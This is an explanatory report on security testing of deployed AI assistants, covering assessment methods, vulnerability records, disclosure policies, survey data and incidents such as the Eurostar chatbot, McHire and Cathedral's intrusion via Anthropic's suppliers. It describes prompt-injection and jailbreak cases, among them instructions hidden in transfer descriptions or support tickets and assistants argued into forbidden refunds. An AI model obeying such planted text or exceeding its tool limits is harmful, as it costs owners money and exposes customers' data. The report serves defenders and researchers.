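# Security testing of deployed AI systems and the risks of sharing what it finds

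## What a security assessment of an AI system covers and what records it leaves

A security assessment of an AI system is a search for its weaknesses, by scanning, review or simulated attack, so that its owner can fix them before an attacker uses them. The owner is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it, whether or not it built the underlying model. Companies have assessed ordinary software this way for decades. Systems built on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, need the same checks and some new ones. The model acts on plain language, so an attacker can use ordinary sentences instead of code.

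An assessment leaves behind test reports, bug reports and entries in tracking databases. These records describe vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone make a system do what its owner meant to prevent. The records are meant for the people who fix the vulnerabilities, but anyone who wants to repeat the attack can also use them.

### The parts of one assistant and how each can fail

An online shop might use a customer-service assistant that reads customers' messages, searches the shop's internal documents and can issue refunds. The shop rents the model from an outside provider. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, describes the same arrangement for customer chatbots at retailers, hospitals and local councils.

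| Part | What it does | One weakness | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes replies and decides when to use a tool | A customer finds a wording that gets past its refusals | Model |
| System instructions | Tell the model its role and the refund rules | A customer gets the model to repeat them word for word | Model |
| Document store | Supplies policies, product pages and past support tickets | An old ticket contains an order addressed to the assistant, which obeys it | Model |
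| Tools | Look up orders and issue refunds | A customer argues the model into a refund that the rules forbid | Model |
| Accounts | Tie each conversation to a customer | The server accepts a conversation number without checking whose it is | Ordinary software |
| Hosting | Runs the website, the server and the search software | A downloaded file contains malicious code, which runs when the server loads it | Ordinary software |

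A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the assistant will read, such as a support ticket, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user or owner.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the customer's text so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the old ticket as one stretch of text, and predicts what text comes next based on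 all of it.

Specialists disagree about how to define jailbreaking and prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's position. In a direct prompting attack, which includes jailbreaks, the attacker is the system's user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker alters material that the system will read later. The developer Simon Willison complained in January 2024 that an earlier edition misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Whatever the attack is called, its route matters to the shop, because a customer who types a jailbreak leaves a record in the chat, while someone who planted an instruction in an old ticket may never have opened the chat window.

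Some of these attacks take very little skill. In research that NIST cites, a handful of fixed requests to repeat the conversation extracted more than 60% of system instructions from certain models in some tests. Similar requests can extract rows of a database that the assistant should only summarise.

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications of this kind. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported that the August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency means that a system can take actions beyond its intended scope, for example when the shop's refund tool accepts any amount the model sends. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported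 that prompt injection has ranked first in three consecutive editions despite relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking therefore reflects practitioners' judgement more than a count of harm done.

Real chatbots tend to have both types of flaw. In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners published its findings on the chatbot run by Eurostar, the cross-Channel rail operator. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* lists prompt injection and a way round the model's safeguards, along with two ordinary web flaws: conversation numbers that the system did not verify, and HTML injection, which lets an outsider insert web-page code. In May 2026 people discovered that Meta's AI support assistant would add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account during a password reset (Krebs on Security, 2026). This case is harder to classify,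 because the bot accepted a request that it should have refused and no check outside the bot stopped the change.

Flaws can also come from third-party components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that people still upload malicious model files to popular sharing platforms, where security checks fail to flag them. This risk can affect even a shop that rents its main model, if it downloads a small one to run its document search.

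### Which systems count as sensitive and externally facing

A system is sensitive if its compromise would expose protected data or disrupt an important service. Microsoft, in its guidance on assessing the security risk of AI, suggests five levels of severity that help an owner decide:

- Critical: the model takes in sensitive personal data, classified data or data under compliance rules such as those for payment cards and health records; or a compromise could badly damage the business, injure or kill people, or affect critical infrastructure.
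- High: the model takes in sensitive personal or confidential data, or a compromise would do large but contained damage to the business.
- Medium: part of the training data is sensitive, or the application faces the business without being critical to it.
- Low: the model is not in production and holds no information about models that are.
- Informational: the data is unclassified and comes from a vetted source, or the model is not in production.

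The critical and high levels together roughly match what people ordinarily mean by sensitive. The shop's assistant belongs in one of them, since customers write to it about names, addresses, orders and sometimes card payments. It is less clear which one, because sensitive personal data appears under both, and two careful owners could rate the same assistant differently. Microsoft leaves the rating to each organisation, but says that data or systems that were of critical concern before anyone added machine learning should remain so afterwards.

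A system is externally facing if people or content outside the organisation can reach it, directly or through the documents, web pages and messages it reads. This includes some systems that look internal on a network diagram. If the shop removed its chat window and let only its own staff use the assistant, to summarise customers' emails, the assistant would have no public address, but anyone could still put text in front of the model by sending an email. NIST calls this capability resource control and lists it separately from query access, the ability to send the model questions.

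Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack of this kind on a bank's app. The attacker sends the victim two euro cents and writes instructions in the transfer's description field. When the victim later asks the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, it fetches the description with the other transaction data, treats it as an instruction and can then show a phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's device or the assistant. Blue41, which ran the test and sells protection against such attacks, showed that the attack was possible but gave no evidence that criminals had used it.

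### Kinds of assessment

Scanning, the testing method that takes the least effort, uses a program to compare the system's parts with lists of known flaws. At the shop, it would find an outdated web library or a server port left open. Some scanners also send the model known jailbreaks, but scanners do poorly with anything that depends on meaning. NIST considers scanning useful against some supply-chain risks in model files, but holds that finding behaviour planted inside a model will take new methods. Patient people can find many flaws without scanners. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* reports that the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire's work on such agents brought in over $50,000 in a few weekends, without automated scanners, from bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Intigriti is a bug bounty company and De Ceukelaire a founding member,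 so publishing the figure also promotes its business.

In a penetration test, a person tries to break into the system, within limits agreed with its owner, and combines small flaws into an attack. For example, a tester who notices that the shop's server accepts any conversation number would try a stranger's number, read the conversation, and see whether the address in it is enough to pass the refund check.

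In red teaming, people or programs play an attacker with a goal, such as getting an undeserved refund. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built a group of AI agents that takes account of a company's policy and plays a customer seeking personal benefit. Its tailored persuasion worked better than standard jailbreak wordings or emotional manipulation. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, did not give the attacker the rules. Their simulated customer approached a retail assistant with a cover story, changed its approach when the assistant resisted, and pressed for something the assistant's written rules forbade, such as a refund to a new gift card at an outside email address. Six models failed in 28% to 48% of the scored attempts, including cases in which the model refused the forbidden request but then failed to complete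 the permitted alternative. When the customer first completed a harmless errand in the same conversation, the average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%, a weakness that is not on a scanner's list of known flaws.

Monitoring the live system can catch weaknesses the testers missed, but only once someone tries to exploit them. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, so a run of failed refund calls from one account may be the earliest sign of an attack.

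An audit compares the owner's controls with a written standard. It would show that nobody at the shop reviews the logs, or that new versions go live without a test, but not whether a sad story could get the model to pay out money. Microsoft's assessment is largely an audit. It adapts the international security standard ISO 27001, and the owner works through a list of controls, notes the gaps and repeats the exercise "annually or bi-annually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. Sotiropoulos ties the interval to risk, with continuous, daily or weekly action in high-risk cases and quarterly or annual action in lower-risk ones. By that measure, a yearly check gives little protection for an assistant that pays out money, particularly when its provider can update the model at any time.

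### What a vulnerability record contains

Suppose a red team gets an improper refund out of the shop's assistant. The record would have four main entries:

- Affected part: the refund tool, reached through the customer chat, with the versions of the model and the system instructions on the day of the test.
- Steps to reproduce: the account and order to set up, the messages to send and their sequence, and how many attempts out of how many succeeded.
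- Impact: a refund to a gift card outside the customer's account, up to the tool's limit for each order.
- Suggested fix: make the refund service itself, outside the model, reject any destination that is not already on the account.

The steps need more detail than they would for a web form. A model may give different answers to the same message, and its behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and what it has just read, so the messages alone may not be enough for a repairer to reproduce the fault. For each of 3,876 simulated attacks on AI agents, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores the agent's set-up, scripts that fill the simulated accounts with data, the exact sequence of hostile inputs, and a program that checks whether the harm occurred. Anyone with the platform can replay an attack, and do so again after a repair to check whether the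 repair holds.

Their results also indicate how much such detail helps an attacker. When Chen and colleagues put the malicious goals to the agents plainly, almost all refused. They then replayed stored attacks that they had tuned on a different agent. In customer service, attacks hidden in material the agent used succeeded 23.4% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and 75.1% of the time against an agent built with Google's development kit on Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are a poor guide to today's products, because the team had selected attacks that worked on the original target and both models have since had successors. Still, replaying a recorded attack worked far more often than asking plainly. Knowing only that a bad refund was possible would hardly have helped an attacker, but the steps for getting one from one system often worked on another.

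The other entries also help an attacker. The impact shows which flaw is worth exploiting, and the suggested fix points to the missing check. When many owners use the same component, naming the affected part identifies other victims. *Wild Chatbots* (Landerer, Martinez and colleagues) identified thousands of websites whose chatbot plugins had serious vulnerabilities, and a record about one such plugin applies to every site that has installed it. Removing the details does not solve the problem, because a note that says only "the assistant can be tricked into refunds" gives the person repairing the system nothing to test.

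Instructions of this kind can spread quickly. The Meta password trick circulated in Telegram channels as a method others could copy, and people there began advertising stolen account names for sale, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. In Microsoft's scheme, the likelihood of an attack depends on how available the model and the attack techniques are. A customer-service assistant is available to everyone by design, so secrecy could reduce that likelihood only by making the techniques harder to find.

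But the shop can rarely keep the record to itself. It cannot retrain a model it rents, and other suppliers may own the chat window or the server, so each supplier needs some of the detail to fix its part. Records also go from suppliers to the shop, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to make sure their suppliers report vulnerabilities on discovery and respond to them. Outsiders who find a flaw often follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner or vendor privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Owners do not always welcome these reports. Eurostar accused the people who reported flaws in its chatbot of blackmail.

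Researchers who publish their test methods face the same difficulty. Hashemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark contains working strategies that could help someone manipulate assistants already in use, and they call for safeguards on its release. They have also put the code and data online, where anyone can get them, including the people who defend such assistants.

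## How much deployed AI is tested, and what outsiders have found

Most figures on how often organisations test their AI are self-reported. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January 2026, surveyed 804 respondents about cyber risk and defence. In the survey, 64% said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of its AI tools, up from 37% in the 2025 edition. This included 40% who reported periodic reviews and 24% who reported a single assessment. Roughly a third had no process.

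The Forum welcomes the periodic reviews as progress "towards continuous assurance", but it asked about checks before deployment, so the answers provide little information about tools already in use. The online shop with the customer-service assistant could review the assistant in January, launch it in February and connect the refund tool in April, and it would count among the 64% even if nobody tested a refund. The figure may also cover checks of very different depth, since respondents could count either a supplier's answers to a questionnaire or two weeks of simulated attacks as a process.

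A rise of 27 percentage points in a year is large enough that many organisations probably introduced a check during 2025, even if the two samples differed somewhat.

Concern about AI security is more common than checks on it. In the same survey, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The survey also found that 77% of organisations use AI in their own defences, for example to detect phishing emails or unusual activity on a network. If the same respondents answered the questions about using AI and checking its security, at least 13% of organisations use AI in their defences without reporting any process for checking whether it is secure.

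### A testing company's survey

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and sells security testing, surveyed 303 security leaders in January and February 2026. Stephens presents the results on the company's website in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t* (CISOs are chief information security officers) and recommends continuous testing that combines seven methods. He runs a security consultancy and a marketing agency for security firms. Both he and HackerOne stand to gain if readers conclude that their own organizations test too little.

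Among the organisations surveyed, 94% had added AI or machine-learning systems in the past year, and 66% said that most of their systems undergo formal security testing. The first figure includes any organisation that added even one system, while the second includes only those that test more than half of their systems, so the difference between them does not measure a gap in coverage, as Stephens suggests. The 66% is more useful by itself. About a third of security leaders did not say that their organisation formally tests most of its AI, and an organisation that does test most of its systems could still leave four in ten untested.

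The number is close to the Forum's 64%, but the two do not confirm each other because they measure different things. Formally testing most systems is harder than having some process for assessing tools, so fewer organisations should manage it. HackerOne may have surveyed organisations that take security more seriously than average, or its respondents may have overstated how much they test.

These leaders can also report only on the systems they know about. Only 55% said they fully track the AI that staff use without approval, while 33% track it partially and 10% informally. If a sales team signs up for an assistant with a company credit card and pastes customer lists into it, the security leader may leave that assistant out of their answers. The share of AI in use that nobody has tested is therefore probably higher than the answers suggest.

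In the same survey, about 54% of organisations said they planned within the next 12 months to begin using external testers who focus on AI, which implies that more than half had no such testers at the time.

The survey's most alarming figures are the hardest to use because they combine very different problems. Stephens reports that 84% of organisations experienced AI-related attacks or vulnerabilities in the past year, which includes both thefts of customer data and flaws that a tester found and the owner fixed. One of the most common categories, at 46%, is failures of model behaviour, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Hallucinations can cause harm, but they don't require an attacker.

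HackerOne also estimates that each additional AI system is associated with about $300,000 in extra risk. Organisations with eight to ten AI systems reported more attacks and higher costs than those with about two, and the pattern persisted as organisations used more testing methods. Organisations with many AI systems are likely to be bigger, attract more attackers and employ more people who look for attacks, so this pattern could arise whether or not testing works. It is therefore not evidence for or against Stephens's advice to combine seven methods.

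### What developers disclose about their agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer, Noam Kolt and colleagues from several universities, is based on public information, which anyone can check, unlike survey answers. It covered 30 AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five operated a web browser and thirteen handled workflows inside companies. The researchers looked for 45 items of information about each agent in its documentation, website, demonstrations, papers and governance documents, as these stood on 31 December 2025. They did not test the agents.

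They found no results from developers' internal safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Thirteen agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

These numbers measure disclosure, and a developer may test thoroughly but publish nothing, to avoid helping attackers. But that risk doesn't explain why most developers don't say whether a third party tested their agent, since a developer can announce that an outside firm tested its agent in March without describing any flaws.

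Staufer and colleagues also gave the companies four weeks to submit corrections. By publication, 23% had responded, and only four had made substantive comments. This makes it somewhat more likely that the researchers did not miss any public results. It is weaker evidence about private testing, since a busy company may ignore an academic project whether or not it has unpublished results.

The distinction matters less to an organisation that wants to buy an agent, because it cannot rely on a test it does not know about unless the seller shows it the report in private. It also cannot assume that the maker of the underlying model has tested the agent. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The agent's developer adds its own software, and the customer adds its own data and permissions. The researchers found that none of these parties is clearly responsible for evaluating the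 combined system. In the shop's case, the model's provider may have tested for jailbreaks, but it has never seen the refund tool.

The index covers prominent general-purpose products, using criteria such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The shop's assistant would not qualify, nor would most customer-service bots that organisations have set up for themselves.

### Whether outsiders can report what they find

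Outsiders often find weaknesses that an owner's testers have missed, but they need somewhere to send a report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors receive such reports. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, counting each company once even if it sold several products. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on the main bug bounty platforms, through search engines, on the vendor's website and in "security.txt" files, a standard place for a website to publish its security contact. They left out companies that merely install a vendor's chatbot on their site, as a shop might.

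Researchers found no public reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36% of the sample. About a quarter of those vendors published a statement about their security, so 27% of the sample has neither. Another 40% run a bug bounty, 16% accept reports under a published policy without paying for them, and 8% give only a contact address. Ten of the bounties are private, so only invited researchers can see which products they may test.

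Only 8% of companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that these platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than an app on the open internet, which would make the lack of a channel less serious.

A channel may still not be open to flaws in AI. Only 48 of the 264 vendors, or 18%, mention AI in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies name a type of flaw as one the vendor will accept or as one it excludes:

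| Type of flaw | What it could mean for the shop's assistant | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | One customer can read another customer's conversation | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | A customer gets the assistant to do something only staff may do | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | Someone copies the model by sending it large numbers of questions | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | Someone plants false examples in the data that trains the model | 6 | 1 |
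| Prompt injection | An old support ticket contains orders, which the assistant follows | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | The assistant gives a customer dangerous advice | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | A customer finds a wording that gets past the refusals | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | The assistant invents a returns policy | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors accept reports of flaws that would also be flaws in ordinary software, such as access to a stranger's data. They accept most reports of attacks on the model that could cause them to lose valuable property or affect other users. They tend to exclude cases where the model simply produces something it should not.

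Their reasons vary. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may be impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely. Meta excludes results that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excludes some issues that it cannot fix directly. Eight vendors cite a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regard the behaviour as expected.

Google's first reason is sensible for a chatbot that only writes text, because a user who gets it to write a rude poem usually harms nobody else. The reason is much weaker for an assistant with tools. A customer who talks a shop's assistant into a refund is also acting in their own session, but the shop pays for it. Five of the vendors that most actively encourage AI reports make exceptions where the finder can demonstrate harm, and some accept a flaw only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. Vendors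 may also accept reports that their bounties exclude. Google, for instance, has a separate programme for reports of abuse.

Two thirds of policies that mention AI also contain some form of safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of policies that do not mention AI. They set a time for replying more often too, at 65% against 31%. Someone testing an AI product under a policy that never mentions AI therefore has less assurance that the vendor will reply, and less protection if the vendor responds with accusations, as Eurostar did.

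Pay is less of a problem. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty pay on the same scale as for other flaws, nine pay more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four pay less.

These policies have changed quickly. The first one Piao and colleagues found that mentioned AI was Tripadvisor's in December 2018, which excluded the company's AI product. Few others mentioned AI until 2023. At least twenty companies made AI-related changes in 2024, and more than fifteen did so by August 2025. The share of vendors without a channel may well have fallen since.

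Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. Most of the incidents involved harmful or misleading content, which vendors often exclude from bounties. This suggests that bounties attract few reports about the failures the public sees most. Technical attacks may be more common than the database suggests, because a user who receives an offensive answer can post a screenshot, but the victim of a data leak may never learn of it.

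As Piao and colleagues point out, a vendor without a reporting channel may still employ its own testers or hire a firm. Having a channel also doesn't ensure that a system is tested, since the reports may cover everything except the part that matters. But without a channel, an outsider who comes across a serious flaw has to guess whom to tell.

### Paradox and the McDonald's hiring assistant

Paradox, a company that sells hiring software, added a public contact for security reports only after outsiders had found a serious flaw in its product McHire. McDonald's uses McHire to take job applications through a chatbot called Olivia. In the summer of 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into McHire through an old test account whose username and password were both "123456", according to Krebs on Security (2025).

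Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details* describes what the two did next. They applied for a job through the public website, then viewed the application from the administrator's side and saw that its ID number was above 64 million. The numbers were sequential, and when the two entered a lower one, they saw another applicant's conversation with Olivia, including the personal information in it.

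This flaw, which Communications of the ACM calls an insecure direct object reference, resembles the unverified conversation numbers in Eurostar's chatbot. An attacker can exploit either flaw without deceiving the model. A red team could have spent a month trying to manipulate Olivia in the chat window and correctly reported that every attempt failed, while the applicants' records remained open to anyone with the test password.

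It is uncertain how much personal data was accessible. The headline figure of 64 million comes from the ID number, not a count of people whose details the researchers saw. They opened seven records, five of which contained personal information such as a name, email address, phone number and physical address. Paradox says that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate. Seven records are too few to estimate what share contained personal information, but a short program could have gone through every ID number, so even a small share of 64 million would have been a large leak.

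Paradox admitted that none of its previous penetration tests had identified the problem, and Krebs on Security reports that these tests were annual. Nobody had used the test account since 2019. In February of that year, Paradox had announced that it had passed audits against ISO 27001 and SOC 2, an American standard for companies that handle other organisations' data. It is unclear from the admission whether the testers examined the account and overlooked its password, or whether Paradox had not asked them to examine the account. Overlooking the password would be a failure of skill, but even excellent testers would have missed it if the account was out of scope.

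The company responded fairly openly, publishing its own description of the incident and acknowledging that the test account should have been shut down. According to Fox News, it also revoked the account's credentials, closed the vulnerable connection, started a bug bounty and set up the security contact. The company said that only the researchers had used the account and that it had no evidence of a leak.

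McDonald's called the flaw unacceptable. It said it had ordered its supplier, Paradox, to fix the problem immediately and that Paradox did so the same day. Computing reported that the repair took two days, though the two accounts may measure from different starting points. McDonald's is the system's owner, but the penetration tests that missed the flaw were Paradox's.

Krebs on Security also found that password-stealing malware had infected a Paradox administrator's device, and it appears that someone had recently offered remote access to that device for sale. Paradox's assurance about the test account does not cover this. Such malware can also steal the cookies that keep a user logged in, which may let a thief skip the password and the second login step. An attacker with these cookies would not need a weakness in the hiring website, so a penetration test of the website would not have revealed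 the danger.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government and business. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post had reviewed. According to the draft, Cathedral's AI agents exploited vulnerabilities in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral said the agents took under 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on the workplace chat service Slack.

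Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let a thief run a copy).

The two companies disagree about how long the intrusion took. Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, said it took "several days", according to *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026). Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Both durations could be right if Cathedral counted only from when the agents turned to the suppliers' software. If Anthropic's description is accurate,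 the failed attempts also suggest that its own software was harder to break into than the software it buys.

Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty, but Graham called its approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several vulnerabilities in third-party products. Anthropic had therefore not invited outsiders to test this route, and it is unclear whether its own staff or the software's makers had done so. Such a limit is understandable, since a company cannot easily give strangers permission to attack someone else's product, but it does not stop intruders from using the weaknesses it excludes.

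The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), reports that an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had already criticised the company for, among other things, relying on conventional business software.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to a statement in Chowdhary (2026), *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Anthropic informed federal officials, disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the vulnerabilities. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with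 good research practice. Cathedral notified the suppliers but withheld their names for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check how difficult the attack was.

Neither company is neutral. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and, according to a government official cited by 凤凰网, has recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic has a reputation to protect. The most useful judgement comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who read the report at the Washington Post's invitation and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, the risk from connecting outside applications to a company's systems is common and hard to manage, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

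This case is weaker evidence about deployed AI than the McDonald's one, since no AI product was at fault and an ordinary company with the same suppliers might have been equally exposed. It does show that an organisation can test its model and the software it writes and still leave sensitive data exposed through a service it subscribes to. In early November OpenAI, a competitor, announced that Cathedral would help test its defences and that it was more than quadrupling its bounties for critical findings. Wright notes that it was unclear whether this was a new increase or one from the previous year.

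### Whether more frequent testing would have helped

The two cases do not establish a need for continuous assessment, which recurs on a short cycle and after every material change for as long as a system is in use. Paradox tested every year and still missed the flaw. If its testers never examined the old account, monthly tests with the same instructions from 2019 to 2025 would have missed it too. A continuous programme that began by listing every account and closing the unused ones would probably have caught it, but so would a single good review in any of those years.

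At Anthropic, monitoring was the continuous part of the defence. It helped end the intrusion, but only after Cathedral had got in. More frequent tests of the suppliers' software might have found the vulnerabilities first, provided the testers had permission to test that software and knew which products were connected to what.

Published cases are also a skewed sample, so counting them cannot show how often testing works. They become public because someone got in, and an organisation whose weekly test found a hole in time to fix it has little reason to announce it.

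The surveys also do not show whether continuous assessment prevents exposures. The Forum asked whether organisations check AI tools before deployment and whether they do so more than once, but it did not relate the answers to later breaches. HackerOne asked about attacks, but the organisations it surveyed differed in size, in how many AI systems they run and in how hard they look for problems. To measure the effect of continuous assessment, someone would have to follow similar organisations that test similar systems at different intervals, and have the same outside team count the weaknesses that remain.

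## Why a passed test does not last, and what continuous assessment can do about it

Without a study that follows similar organisations over time, the case for continuous assessment rests on arithmetic and on experiments in which attackers adapt to a defence. A passed test can lose its value in three ways: someone changes the system, attackers find better methods, or the testers made too few attempts to reveal an existing weakness. More frequent testing helps with all three, but it helps much less if every test repeats the last one.

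### Changes to the system

According to Check Point's *AI Security Is Never Finished*, a passed test is evidence only about one system, in one configuration, at one moment. Check Point is a security company and benefits when customers test repeatedly. Still, the online shop's assistant could easily change in several ways between two yearly tests:

| Change | How it could undo a clean result | What to test before release |
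|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Wording that the old model refused may work on the new one | Known attacks, then attacks adapted to the new model |
| The shop rewrites the system instructions | A friendlier assistant may also grant more exceptions | Requests that the refund rules forbid |
| The shop adds product reviews to the document store | Strangers can now put text in front of the model | Prompt injections placed in a review |
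| The shop connects the refund tool | A successful attack now costs money | Refunds to the wrong person or card, or for the wrong amount |
| A supplier updates the chat window | A new fault may expose other customers' conversations | Access from a second customer's account |

The shop decides when to make most of these changes, so it can test them before customers use them. Updates to a rented model are harder to test beforehand, because the provider may release them without warning. The shop would need advance notice, or a fixed version of the model that it replaces only after testing the new one.

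Replacing the model can change the result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed more than 2,400 prompt injections that had already worked on at least one model. The injections succeeded 45% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model had an advantage because nobody had tuned any of these attacks to it. A single setting can matter too. The attacks worked on Moonshot's Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 35% of the time when it did not.

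Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) write in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that organisations often change their systems without testing for every kind of failure. They add that even an unchanged system can get worse as the world comes to differ from the data used to train it. Both claims are plausible, but the paper does not measure how often either happens.

### How long a weakness stays open

Suppose that weaknesses appear at random times, the owner tests every T days, and each repair takes r days. A weakness may appear the day before a test or the day after one, so on average it waits half the interval for the next test. It then stays open until someone finishes the repair:

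average days open = T/2 + r

If a system is tested once a year and repairs take 30 days, a weakness stays open for an average of 365/2 + 30 = 212.5 days. Testing every 30 days reduces that average to 15 + 30 = 45 days.

Real tests miss things. If each test catches a given weakness with probability d, the weakness survives one test with probability 1 − d, two tests with probability (1 − d)², and so on. These probabilities add up to (1 − d)/d, the average number of tests it survives. Each of those misses keeps it open for another T days:

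average days open = T/2 + r + T(1 − d)/d

To get the average number of weaknesses open at any time, multiply the number that appear each day by the average number of days each stays open. The results for six new weaknesses a year and 30-day repairs are:

| Time between tests | Days open, perfect tests | Number open, perfect tests | Days open, tests that catch half | Number open, tests that catch half |
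|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 212.5 | 3.5 | 577.5 | 9.5 |
| 90 days | 75 | 1.2 | 165 | 2.7 |
| 30 days | 45 | 0.7 | 75 | 1.2 |
| 1 day | 30.5 | 0.5 | 31.5 | 0.5 |

Moving from yearly to monthly tests makes a large difference, particularly when tests miss a lot, because each miss under a yearly schedule leaves the weakness open for another year. After that, repair time matters more. If monthly tests are perfect, switching to daily ones shortens the time each weakness stays open by 14.5 days, while keeping them monthly and halving the repair time shortens it by 15.

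The formula generously assumes that every repair works and that every test has a fresh chance of catching what the last one missed. Testers who repeat the same checks tend to miss the same weakness each time. For the old McHire account, d may have been zero. The formula also gives trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight, and an open weakness may never attract an attacker.

Weaknesses don't appear entirely at random either, since the owner's changes introduce many of them. If the shop passes its yearly test in January and connects a badly protected refund tool in April, the next test comes about nine months after the weakness appears, well above the average wait. A test before the April release could have caught the weakness.

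Suppose that four of the six weaknesses a year come from the shop's own changes and that a perfect test before each release catches them. Only the other two reach the live system. With yearly tests for those two, about 1.2 weaknesses are open at any time, compared with 3.5 under yearly tests alone. Monthly tests would lower that to about 0.2. The four-to-two split is invented, but an owner could estimate the real one by checking when past weaknesses entered the system.

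### How many attempts a test needs

A model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Testers who try an attack only a few times can therefore miss a weakness that an attacker finds by repeating it.

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all fail. If the true success rate were 1% per attempt, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but they cannot rule out 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

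If every attack attempt in a test fails, the highest success rate still consistent with that result is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even then, an attacker who makes 100 attempts could have a nearly 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers also have to restart the count when the model changes, because results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

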